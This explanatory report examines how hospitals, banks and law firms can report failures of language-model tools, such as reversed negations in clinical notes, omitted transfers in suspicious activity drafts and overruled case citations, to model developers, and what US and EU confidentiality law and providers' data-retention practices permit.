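# Reporting AI failures from hospitals, banks and law firms to model developers

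## What is failure data, and who holds it?

Hospitals, banks and law firms use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to write clinical notes, draft reports to the authorities and search case law. The models sometimes make mistakes. Failure data is any information showing that a model in use gave a wrong, harmful or unauthorised result, from a full transcript of the exchange to a simple count of failures. The company that trained the model could use this data to fix the fault, but most of it is in patient records, account histories and client files that the organisation using the model has to keep confidential.

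A *developer* is the company that trains the model. An *application vendor* builds a product on that model and sells it. A *deployer*, here a hospital, bank or law firm, uses the product in its own work. Some deployers buy directly from the developer. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI failure as unintended, incorrect or unsafe behaviour by an AI component that causes immediate technical harm. Failure data also includes errors that harmed nobody, such as one a doctor catches before signing the note, because they are still worth reporting.

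A *systemic weakness* is a fault in the model itself that recurs across customers. If a hospital writes a confusing template, the fault is local and the hospital can fix it. A single hospital may not be able to tell the two kinds of fault apart, which is a major reason to pass failure data back to the developer.

Three invented examples show what such data looks like:

- A hospital's note-writing tool listens to a consultation and drafts the record. The patient reports no chest pain, which doctors write as "denies chest pain". The draft reads "chest pain".
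- A bank's assistant drafts a suspicious activity report, the document in which a bank tells the authorities about possible money laundering. The draft leaves out a key transfer.
- A law firm's research tool cites an overruled case, meaning one that a later court has declared no longer binding.

### Who sees what

In the hospital, speech recognition turns the audio into text. The vendor's software adds standing instructions (the system prompt), may add material from the patient's record (retrieval), and sends everything to the developer's model. The model returns a draft, which the vendor's software formats and shows to the doctor.

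The doctor sees the draft and knows what the patient said, but doesn't see the vendor's instructions or the model's raw response. The vendor knows its instructions and software, and sees the text going in and out if its contract allows. The developer's servers handle the finished prompt and the response, but the developer may not be able to tell from these how the vendor put the prompt together, or whether the doctor corrected the draft, signed it unread or threw it away.

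Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe this as normal in AI supply chains, where each party sees and controls the components it manages and typically nobody observes all of them together. They argue that publishing the model's weights would not fix this, because the software around an open model can stay closed. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised data, also makes it harder to tell where a failure came from. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data. A failure in one of those products might come from OpenAI's training or from the firm's.

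*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses "upstream" for the end of a path nearer its origin and "downstream" for the end nearer the user. Products travel downstream, so failure data has to travel upstream. *Information Flow* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, notes that information is lacking in both directions. Deployers may lack what they need to use a system properly, and developers may not know where it runs and what has gone wrong there. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, one medical group reports that it could judge the safety of its scribe only from the outputs because the underlying models were proprietary.

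Developers most often lack the outcome. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial in outpatient clinics in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported that the scribe had invented content, including drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status. This figure is the share of staff who noticed any invented content, not an error rate. Staff could recognise it because they knew what had happened in the consultation. Banks hold the same kind of knowledge. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes an AI system that writes up accounts suspected of moving criminal money. Analysts review each alert manually and record a verdict.

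Even the deployer may learn of a failure late, or from someone else. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, examined briefs that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. The briefs cited real authorities but attributed three invented quotations to them, and claimed that the court had reversed a sentencing enhancement it had upheld. The lawyer had not checked, but the judges noticed, helped by an unchanged file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They sent their opinion to the chief judges of two courts and to the Kentucky bar's disciplinary clerk, but not to Thomson Reuters. The company can read the published opinion, which contains neither the prompt nor the original draft.

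Urging doctors to check their notes does not close this gap by itself. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) recommended that scribe vendors require users to attest that they have reviewed each note. An attestation records that someone reviewed the note, but not necessarily what they corrected.

Contracts can further limit what the developer can see. Under *zero data retention* (ZDR), the developer does not keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them. If a hospital complains about an exchange a week later, the developer has no copy of it. Any surviving evidence is with the deployer or the vendor, and confidentiality rules limit what either may send.

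### What a developer needs from a report

A developer has to reproduce the failure, find its cause, estimate how often it happens and confirm that a fix worked. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case in which all four were hard. In August and September 2025, three bugs made its Claude models' answers worse. After users began complaining, the company took weeks to find the causes, partly because its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

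**Reproducing** a failure means running the same input and getting the same wrong result. Models choose their words partly at random, so one attempt may not be enough. One of Anthropic's bugs also changed depending on what the machine had computed just before and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time. Engineers eventually isolated the bug in a short piece of code, which they shared with the engineers who had written the faulty algorithm. That code, which contained no customer's words, was also failure data.

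A report also has to identify the system. Developers consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) said they need to know the model, its version, the channel through which the customer reached it, and the location. Most of the 12 reporting systems the paper compares have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Better forms would not entirely solve this, because the deployer may not know these details. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes for *One note in three* and could not get a version identifier from any of them.

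**Locating the cause** means deciding whether a failure came from the model, the serving infrastructure (the machines and software that run it), the retrieval step, the prompt or the user. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) distinguishes errors of reasoning inside the model, problems of input and context that exist before it generates anything, and operational faults in the system around it. *FailureAtlas* (2026) adds cases where a provider changes the model's behaviour without announcement, for instance by routing requests to a smaller variant, which makes reports harder to compare over time. Anthropic's users thought they were seeing a worse model, but the faults were in the serving infrastructure.

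One way to find which step caused a failure is to replay events with a single step corrected. *DeFA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures in multi-step AI agents, assesses whether a correct action at each suspect step would have turned failure into success. It uses the full record of a short run; for longer runs, it uses summaries plus every suspect step in full. Without such a record, there is little to correct and replay. Even with one, it is sometimes impossible to identify a single cause because, as Neumann and Singh point out, components can interact so that only their combination fails.

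**Estimating frequency** requires a count of failures, the number of uses they came from, and a fixed rule for what counts as a failure. Anthropic's first bug, which sent requests to the wrong servers, affected about 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. For requests to the same model through Amazon's cloud, the share peaked at 0.18%, and through Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Hospitals using different routes would have given accurate but very different accounts of the bug.

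The rule for counting failures can matter as much as the route. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through their three scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. AI reviewers verified the failures and were instructed to reject any doubtful finding. When the team re-reviewed a fifth of the notes and changed only that instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors that the reviewers confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Comparing two hospitals' error counts is therefore of little use unless both used the same standard.

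**Confirming a fix** requires a case the developer can rerun, many times if the failure is intermittent. Suppose a prompt fails 1% of the time and the developer's repair does nothing. The chance of 100 clean runs is still 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it falls below 5% only after roughly 300 runs. A developer can't do this test with a complaint that lacks a rerunnable case. Anthropic's existing evaluations had not detected the degradation, and the company later built more sensitive ones.

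### The forms of failure data, from most to least revealing

| Form | What the hospital would send | What the developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The consultation text, the vendor's instructions, any retrieved records, the draft note | Try to reproduce the failure, search each step for the cause, retest after a fix |
| De-identified case | The same, after removing or replacing details so that nobody can readily identify the patient | The same, provided the changes did not remove whatever set off the failure |
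| Minimal test case | The smallest input that still fails in the same way, perhaps "Patient denies chest pain" and a request for a summary | Reproduce and retest quickly; learn little about faults outside the model |
| Category label | "Reversed negation in a clinical note" | Search for the problem with its own tests |
| Count | "14 reversed negations in 2,000 notes" | Estimate frequency, compare months or versions |

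The forms are listed by how much each reveals about the event, and therefore, roughly, about the patient. Ranking them by usefulness would give a different order. A bare count gives a frequency, which a transcript of one event does not. An engineer may well prefer a minimal test case to the transcript behind it, because somebody has already removed everything irrelevant. Usually only someone at the deployer or the vendor can do this, and they need time and access to the model.

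Labels only cover failures that someone has already named. Fox and colleagues sorted their findings with categories from earlier research and found one failure that fitted none of them. A clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead, but two of the products recorded the splint as applied.

### How far the confidential facts come away from the failure

The hospital's error is the easiest to separate from the patient's record, at least in principle. "Patient denies chest pain" could come from any of millions of records, and if the model gets that sentence wrong without the rest of the record, the hospital can report the error without mentioning a patient. Simulated consultations also reveal similar errors. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) describes tests, reported by Ontario's auditor general, in which 12 of 20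 scribes recorded a different drug from the one prescribed in staged conversations between doctors and patients. Fox and colleagues, also without using real patients, found the reverse of the chest pain error, with reported swelling and redness turned into denials.

Reporting is harder when the system handles the short sentence correctly and fails only on the full consultation. More of the record then has to be shared, and the error may not come from the model. *NSIDDx* (2026), a diagnostic system, had 26 cases in which a step that matches symptoms to a standard medical vocabulary turned denied symptoms into positive ones. For example, it changed a denial of haemoptysis (coughing blood) to haemoptysis. Speech recognition may also cause the error. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe rendered the stomach drug pantoprazole as *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care". If the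 error comes from speech recognition, a typed test case will not reproduce it, and the vendor needs a recording of the patient's voice.

In the bank's case, the failure consists of confidential facts. To show that a draft left out a transfer, the bank has to share the transfer, the draft, and enough of the account to explain why the transfer mattered. Removing the customer's name leaves the amounts, dates and counterparties, which made the transfer important but could also identify the customer. One write-up in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* is about a customer who received money from 97 counterparties in 180 days and sent it to nine countries. Blurring those figures would also obscure the reason for suspicion. US law also keeps the existence of a suspicious activity report secret, so the bank has to be careful even about admitting that one went wrong.

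Omissions are hard to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to the scribe study, found that AI reviewers perform near chance at spotting what a clinical note leaves out. Bank reports may differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect AI reviewers to do better on them. The cause of an omission may also be hard to locate. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), a system for drafting these reports, the component that writes the narrative works from the findings of earlier modules, so in such a design a transfer could be dropped before it reached the writing model. Occasionally the cause of an error is easier to find. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a draft that said an alert rested on "0 related payment(s)", evidence that did not exist. Its designers traced the sentence to the use of one template for two kinds of explanation, a fault they could describe without any customer's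 data.

The law firm's error involves two public documents, the overruled case and the decision that overruled it. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested models on 236 such pairs from the US Supreme Court. They supplied the later opinion and asked whether it had overruled the earlier case. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 gave it only 75% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are out of date, but the test needed no client's facts and anyone can repeat it.

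It is less clear whether the model's developer is the right recipient. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) reported that Westlaw's research tool relied on overruled or reversed cases. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the version tested predates the current products. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, describes KeyCite as a citation verification tool that flags cases later courts have overruled. If a product with such a checker still cites an overruled case, the checker may have failed or the software may never have consulted it, and the vendor would have to fix either problem. The law firm's own confidential information is the question its lawyer typed, which can reveal the client's position and may be covered by privilege, which keeps certain communications between lawyer and client out of court. If a neutral question produces the same bad citation, the firm can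 leave the lawyer's question out of its report.

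## What do confidentiality rules let a deployer send?

Nobody wrote the confidentiality rules for AI failure reports, so a deployer has to fit its report into permissions meant for other purposes. US health privacy law lists the disclosures a hospital may make and forbids the rest. Banks face different rules for different kinds of information, such as customer balances and suspicious activity reports. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers nearly everything about a client's case, but the client can waive it. In Europe, much depends on what the data is used for.

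### Hospitals

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers hospitals, health insurers and most doctors. Its Privacy Rule forbids them to use or disclose protected health information (PHI) except in the ways it lists. A hospital may send a transcript to anyone the patient has authorised in writing, but few hospitals will seek a signature for every faulty note, so the rule's other permissions matter more.

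Most software suppliers receive PHI as *business associates*, companies that handle it on a hospital's behalf. eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, lists data analysis, quality assurance and patient safety activities among the services that make a company a business associate. A contract between the hospital and the vendor sets out what the vendor may do with the data. If the vendor sends PHI to a developer's model, the developer is normally a subcontractor and has to accept the same restrictions. The hospital can send a failed transcript through the vendor to the developer, so that the developer can investigate it for the hospital.

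The rules are easiest to satisfy when the investigation is for the hospital itself. A hospital may use PHI for its own "health care operations", which in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) include quality assessment and improvement, provided that generalisable knowledge is not the primary purpose of any resulting studies. Finding out why the hospital's scribe dropped the word "denies", and how to prevent it, clearly fits this definition. A study of how often a model drops negations across hospitals may count as research, and the hospital would then need patients' authorisation, a waiver from a review board, or data that the ordinary rules don't cover.

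The rules are less clear when the developer wants to fix the model for all its customers. Under Part 164 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the contract generally can't authorise a business associate to do what the hospital could not. There are exceptions for the business associate's own "proper management and administration" and for data aggregation, which means combining several hospitals' PHI for analyses that serve those hospitals' operations. A vendor with forty hospital customers could use the aggregation exception to compare their failures, if its contracts provide for it. Lawyers dispute whether "management and administration" covers improving a product. Repairing a bug that a hospital reported seems defensible because the hospital benefits too, but training the next model on the patient's transcript is much harder to defend.

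The *minimum necessary* standard also applies, so a hospital has to make reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it sends to what the purpose requires. A full transcript may be justified if the model fails only on the whole consultation, but it is hard to justify if three lines reproduce the error. Someone has to test shorter versions to find out how much is needed, which is the same work as making a minimal test case.

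De-identification removes most of these limits. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) explains that HIPAA does not regulate de-identified data, although other legal or institutional constraints may remain. The paper also describes limited data sets, which are partly de-identified and which a hospital may share for research, public health or health care operations if the recipient signs a data use agreement.

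A vendor that holds a hospital's records may de-identify them only if its contract with the hospital allows it, because the US health department treats de-identifying PHI as a use of PHI. With that permission, the vendor can generally use the de-identified data for its own purposes, including a report to the developer. If the contract doesn't cover de-identification, the vendor has to ask the hospital, even though HIPAA would not restrict the data once de-identified.

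#### The permission for FDA-regulated products

One permission seems well suited to failure reports. eCFR's *§ 164.512 Uses and disclosures* lets a hospital disclose PHI without the patient's authorisation to a company under the jurisdiction of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for activities related to the quality, safety or effectiveness of a regulated product the company is responsible for. The listed purposes include reporting adverse events, product defects and problems with a product's use, enabling repairs, and monitoring the product after it goes on sale. An explanation from the health department, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, adds tracking medical devices as an example. The hospital may report directly to the company, even if nobody has been harmed.

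Whether this permission covers reports to the developer of a general-purpose model depends on what the FDA regulates and who is responsible for it. Software counts as a medical device mainly because of its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some administrative and record-keeping software from the definition. A scribe that only drafts notes will often fall outside it, and then the hospital can't use this permission to report to the vendor or the developer. If the vendor sells a regulated device, such as a tool that uses a language model to help diagnose heart disease, the hospital can report to the vendor about that tool.

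Even then, the permission probably does not cover disclosure to the model developer, unless the developer markets a regulated health product of its own. The recipient must be subject to FDA jurisdiction with respect to the product. The developer supplied a general model, made no medical claim for it, and ordinarily has no FDA obligations for the finished device. One could argue that the supplier of a faulty component has "responsibility" for the product, especially since repairs are among the listed purposes, but the jurisdiction requirement would add little if every supplier met it.

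The permission is also optional. A hospital that uses it must still meet the minimum necessary standard, and it must log the disclosure because the patient may later ask for an account of it. A hospital whose business associate contract already covers the report has little reason to rely on this permission.

#### Patient safety work product

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can also send accounts and analyses of safety events to a *patient safety organisation*, a body listed by the health department. Material that a hospital prepares for such a body and reports to it becomes *patient safety work product*. Litigants generally can't obtain it or use it in court, so staff can write candidly about what went wrong.

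Patient safety work product is also confidential, so the hospital may release it only through listed exceptions. The hospital may give it to a contractor that does patient safety work for it, but the contractor may share it only with the hospital or safety organisation that hired it. The hospital may also release it in a form that identifies no patient, provider or reporter, or with the authorisation of every provider it identifies. Another exception covers the FDA and companies that must report to the FDA about a product, which again excludes most developers of general-purpose models.

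The original medical record never becomes patient safety work product, and neither does information the hospital keeps separately from its safety reporting. So the hospital's analysis of why a doctor signed the wrong note may be protected, but the note itself is not. A hospital that also wants to report the error to the developer is better off writing a second report from the original note and the software's logs. It can send that report under the ordinary HIPAA rules without disclosing the protected analysis.

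### Banks

The main US law on bank customers' data is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which Regulation P implements. A bank generally may not give a consumer's nonpublic personal information to an unaffiliated company unless it has notified the consumer and offered a chance to opt out. "Consumer" here means an individual who uses the bank for personal, family or household purposes. Regulation P doesn't cover a company's account, though the bank's contract with that company may be just as strict.

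The exceptions cover much of what a bank would want to send. A bank may share data with a service provider without offering an opt-out if it has given the customer a privacy notice and the contract limits the provider to the purpose of the service. Other exceptions require neither the notice nor the contract limit. They cover processing a transaction the customer requested, preventing fraud, and controlling the bank's own risks. A recipient under these exceptions may use the data only for the purpose it was sent for, so a developer that receives an account history to diagnose a bank's fraud tool can't use it for general training.

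Regulation P is looser than HIPAA about data without names. It does not cover information that doesn't identify a consumer, such as "blind data" without identifiers like names, addresses or account numbers. A bank could therefore often leave amounts and dates in a report. It couldn't rely on the blind data example if the remaining pattern were distinctive enough to identify someone, as it might be for the customer mentioned earlier who had 97 counterparties.

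The Bank Secrecy Act's regulations prohibit banks and their directors, employees and agents from disclosing a suspicious activity report or any information that would reveal that one exists. Violations can lead to civil and criminal penalties. The rule is meant to keep suspects from learning that a bank has reported them, but it also restricts what banks can tell others. When FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, revised the rule in 2010, it advised banks not to disclose even that they hadn't filed a report. If banks said so whenever they hadn't filed one, a refusal to answer would reveal that they had.

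The regulation does not make the underlying facts, transactions and documents confidential, provided that nobody involved in the transaction learns of the suspicious activity report. A bank may therefore be able to send a list of payments, but not if it labels them "the payments our suspicious activity draft left out". Regulation P still applies to a consumer's payments.

Banks hire companies to help prepare these reports, and the ban extends to a bank's agents. The regulation expressly provides for law enforcement, supervisors and some sharing within a corporate group, but not for sending a draft to a software supplier so that engineers can find a fault. A vendor that already helps prepare the drafts has the best claim to see a failed one, while a developer that has no direct contract with the bank and wants the draft to improve a model for other customers has a poor claim.

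*Confidential supervisory information*, such as an examination report or a regulator's criticism of a bank's controls, belongs to the regulator, and the bank can't release it freely. The Federal Reserve's rules let a bank show it to a technology provider under a written contract if the provider needs it for its services and uses it for nothing else. If an assistant misreads an examination report, the bank may therefore be able to show the passage to the vendor, but the developer can't add it to a test set for future models.

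*Inside information* is information that a company has not made public and that investors would consider important, such as a planned merger. US law mainly punishes people who trade on it or tip others for personal benefit. Sending an AI's faulty summary of a merger to an engineer who owes the bank confidentiality isn't automatically illegal, though the bank would have to keep one more person from trading on the information. The EU's market abuse rules go further and forbid disclosure itself, except in the normal exercise of a job, profession or duties.

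### Law firms

Each American state sets its own confidentiality rule for lawyers. Most follow Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association's (ABA) model rules, which are binding only where a state adopts them. Missouri's version, the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Confidentiality of Information* (1985), is typical. Without the client's informed consent, a lawyer must keep secret anything connected with the client's case, unless handling the case implicitly authorises the disclosure or one of a short list of exceptions applies. The exceptions include preventing death and defending the lawyer against a claim, but not helping a supplier improve its software.

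Implied authority probably covers a report that serves the client, such as a call to the vendor's support desk when a research tool the firm needs breaks in the middle of a case, as long as the firm takes reasonable care over what it reveals. A report sent after the case has closed, to help other firms avoid the same error, benefits the public but does little for the client. The firm needs the client's consent to send it, unless the report reveals nothing about the client.

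Removing the client's name from a prompt may not be enough to let a law firm send it. According to the ABA's *Formal Opinion 511* (2024), a lawyer generally may not disclose even anonymised or hypothetical information if someone who learns it is reasonably likely to work out the client's identity "or the situation involved". HIPAA's de-identification standards concern the patient's identity, but a lawyer must also consider whether someone could recognise the case. For example, if a factory owner wants to know whether an unreported spill is a crime, a competitor in the same town might recognise both the owner and the problem from a prompt that names nobody.

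Consent matters more if the developer trains on what it receives. ABA Formal Opinion 512 (2024), quoted in Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*, requires a lawyer to get the client's informed consent before putting information about the representation into a self-learning tool, because the tool's later output could disclose it. Under the opinion, a general clause in the firm's engagement letter isn't enough. If the contract limits the developer to diagnosing the fault and forbids training, the reason for this requirement largely disappears, although Rule 1.6 still applies.

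#### Can a failure report forfeit privilege?

Lawyers owe their clients a duty of confidentiality. *Privilege* is narrower and limits what a court can force either of them to produce. A client who voluntarily shows a privileged communication to an outsider normally loses the privilege. *Work product* protection covers material prepared for litigation, and it survives many disclosures that would end attorney-client privilege. In 2026, several American courts ruled on how disclosure to an AI company affects privilege and work product protection.

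A defendant facing fraud charges used Claude to outline his defence, and the FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In February, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither privilege nor work product protection covered them (Rakoff, 2026). Claude is not a lawyer, and the defendant's lawyers had not asked him to use it. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed the company to train on users' inputs and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. In the footnote that matters most for failure reports, Rakoff wrote that even if the defendant had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as with any other third party.

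Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, argue that the ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. The ruling is also narrower than it may look, since it left open questions such as a lawyer's own use of AI and the use of tools that aren't public (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). According to an argument in Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era*, business versions of these tools satisfy the confidentiality requirement, but employees who are not lawyers could still fail to meet the other requirements for privilege.

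Civil courts have been more protective. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Colorado magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) held in March that using a mainstream chatbot does not automatically waive work product protection. People typically lose that protection by disclosing material to an adversary or making it substantially more likely that an adversary will get it. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) count four such decisions in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, from Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York. The Michigan decision came a week before Rakoff's written opinion. In the other three, the courts distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which a defendant who had a lawyer acted without that lawyer.

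The two lines of cases conflict less than they seem to, because the four civil decisions protect work product, while the footnote in *Heppner* concerns attorney-client privilege. The risk to a law firm that reports a failure therefore depends on which kind of material is in the prompt. If the prompt contains only the firm's own analysis of a pending case, sending it to a developer is unlikely to let an opponent obtain it. If it contains an email in which the client admits something, the firm risks waiving privilege over the email.

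None of these courts had to decide about a lawyer who deliberately sent a transcript to a developer to get a fault fixed, and some of their reasoning would apply poorly to that situation. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* reports that the Michigan court relied partly on AI programs being "tools, not persons", which doesn't cover the engineers who read a failure report. The firm could still argue for work product protection, because those engineers aren't the client's adversaries. For privilege, it would have to argue that they were helping the lawyer to advise the client. Rakoff accepted that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if a lawyer had directed its use, but that argument is weaker for an engineer working to improve a later model.

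#### Other people's documents

A lawyer's prompt may also contain the other side's documents, which a court's *protective order* can restrict. In *Morgan*, Dominguez Braswell amended the order to bar the parties from putting confidential material into an AI tool unless a contract prohibits the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model". The contract must also restrict disclosure to third parties and allow deletion on request. The amendment was meant to keep confidential documents out of consumer chatbots, but read literally, it also rules out a provider that would keep a failed transcript to improve its model, which is the usual reason for sending one.

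A deployer can breach such an order without deliberately sending anyone a file. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a ruling of 2 December 2026 in a trademark dispute between Airbnb and Alan Tillman, who represented himself. Tillman kept Airbnb's confidential files on his own drive and gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, access to the folder. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. The judge held that giving the agent access was "submitting" the files, and that Tillman should first have certified in writing that certain safeguards were in place, including that he could delete the material from the tool. Tillman had told Airbnb that he could not certify how the provider's own retention and backup systems worked. By the same logic, a firm that gives a vendor's diagnostic agent access to a case folder may have submitted everything in it, even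 if the agent was only looking for one bad citation.

### Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to hospitals, banks and law firms. A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and a *processor* handles the data for the controller, following its instructions. A hospital is normally the controller of its patients' records, and the scribe's vendor is its processor. The vendor needs the hospital's authorisation to engage the model's developer as a further processor, and has to impose the same obligations on the developer.

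These roles depend on what a company does with the data, so one developer can hold both. A developer that examines a failed note at the hospital's request acts as a processor. If it then decides to keep the note as a test for future models, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself. The developer then needs its own legal basis for that use, and the hospital needs one for handing over the data.

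*Purpose limitation* also bars an organisation from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. To judge compatibility, the organisation has to consider the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Repairing the tool that wrote a patient's note is close to the original purpose of treating the patient and keeping a record, while training a general model that will also write advertising copy is far from it.

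Health data is subject to a further restriction because it is a *special category*, which the GDPR forbids anyone to process unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers processing for the quality and safety of health care or medical devices, but only under an EU or national law that provides safeguards. This second exception is somewhat like the American FDA permission, except that a hospital has to find the specific law that allows the processing. A company's "legitimate interests" can justify much ordinary processing, but they are not among the exceptions for health data.

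Removing names has less legal effect under the GDPR than under US rules. Data is *pseudonymised* when its identifying details have been replaced but additional information could still link it to a person. Hallaj and colleagues state the usual position, that pseudonymised data remains personal data and only anonymised data falls outside the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice qualified this in September 2025, when it held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. Coded transcripts may therefore not be personal data for a developer that receives them without the key, but the hospital that holds the key must still treat them as personal data.

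### What each deployer could send

The table applies the US rules to the three invented failures: the scribe that dropped the word "denies", the suspicious activity draft that left out a transfer, and the research tool that cited an overruled case.

| Form | Hospital | Bank | Law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Yes, under business associate contracts and for the hospital's purposes | To a vendor that helps prepare the reports, perhaps; to the developer, no clear permission | With the client's informed consent, or if the repair serves that client's case |
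| De-identified case | Yes | Doubtful, because the draft still shows that a report exists | Only if nobody is reasonably likely to recognise the client or the situation |
| Minimal test case | Yes, if it contains no patient's details | Yes, with invented payments and no link to a real report | Yes, with a neutral question and the two public decisions |
| Count | Yes | Probably, if nobody can connect it to a customer | Yes, in nearly all cases |

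The hospital has the most choice about what to send. "Patient denies chest pain" is not PHI once nothing links it to a patient, and staff may search the real note for that sentence because the hospital is permitted to use PHI for quality improvement. If only the full consultation reproduces the error, whether the developer may see it depends on the contracts. In Europe, the hospital could instruct the developer to investigate, but the developer could not decide by itself to keep the consultation.

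The bank has to be careful about how it labels a report as well as what the report contains. It could give the model a set of invented payments, ask for a summary of all of them and show that the summary omits one. This would reveal no customer and no suspicious activity report. With real payments, the bank would have to comply with Regulation P and avoid revealing why it had collected them, which is hard if the message comes from the department that files suspicious activity reports. A count, such as "one draft in fifty omits a payment", is safer than real payments. The secrecy rule doesn't expressly exempt totals, but a total that identifies nobody is very different from the tip-offs the rule exists to prevent.

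The law firm can usually report its error without consent, because both decisions are public. But it still has to consider what the case and the firm's name reveal together. If the overruled case concerns an obscure point of maritime insurance and the firm has one client in a maritime insurance dispute, naming the firm may reveal which argument it is preparing. The firm could wait until it has filed its brief, or report through someone who will omit its name.

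#### What only contracts or caution forbid

None of these US laws requires zero data retention in general. Deployers choose it for good reasons, including that a developer can't leak data it hasn't kept. Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, advises that zero retention is generally more appropriate for sensitive information, as is switching off the logs that providers keep to detect abuse, but it doesn't prohibit retention. The regulator also points out that when a firm uses a product built on a developer's model, the vendor controls the retention setting, so the firm may not be able to change it even for one failed prompt.

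Contracts can be stricter than the law in other ways. A hospital's agreement may forbid the vendor to de-identify any patient data, even though HIPAA would let the agreement permit it. A corporate client may forbid its law firm to put any of the client's documents into an AI tool, so a report that the law allows would still breach the firm's terms with that client. Vendors' terms can also restrict what a customer may publish about the product's performance.

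Caution also blocks reports that the rules probably allow. A bank's compliance officer has little reason to send one, since the bank bears the penalty for a mistake and other banks get most of the benefit of the fix. That caution is reasonable when the secrecy of suspicious activity reports is at stake, because the law is strict and its permissions are narrow. It is harder to defend for a sentence like "Patient denies chest pain", which a hospital could clear once and then send without asking its lawyers again.

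The parties can change the contractual limits without a change in the law. A hospital could add a clause that lets its vendor de-identify failed notes and send them to the developer solely to diagnose and test faults. A firm with zero data retention could agree to an exception for prompts that a named lawyer has checked and chosen to submit. Neither clause would let the bank send a real draft suspicious activity report, because the obstacle there is the regulation.

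## What do developers see when customers keep their data?

Developers monitor their business customers' traffic mainly to catch misuse. Software scans the prompts and responses, and staff usually read only what it flags. The software is unlikely to flag a clinical note that drops the word "denies" from "patient denies chest pain", so the developer learns of the error only if somebody reports it.

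### What reaches the developer

Businesses usually use a model through the developer's API, the interface that lets their software send prompts to the model. By default, OpenAI logs API traffic to enforce its usage policies. The logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. OpenAI doesn't train on API data unless the customer opts in.

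Anthropic keeps conversations with Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models for 30 days. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after software flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Flagged content can be kept for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

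A faulty note can therefore sit on the developer's servers for a month without anyone there knowing about the error. Developers store even less from some services. OpenAI keeps nothing from its transcription service, even under its default terms, so if a scribe that uses it mistranscribes a drug name, OpenAI has no record of the audio or the text.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer zero data retention (ZDR) only to customers they approve. For those customers, OpenAI leaves content out of its abuse logs, except for images that may show child sexual abuse. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which label text as potentially harmful, so it may know that an exchange was flagged but no longer have the text. The Illinois ARDC warns lawyers that some providers keep abuse logs for about 30 days even when the model itself is set to zero retention, so a firm has to check both settings.

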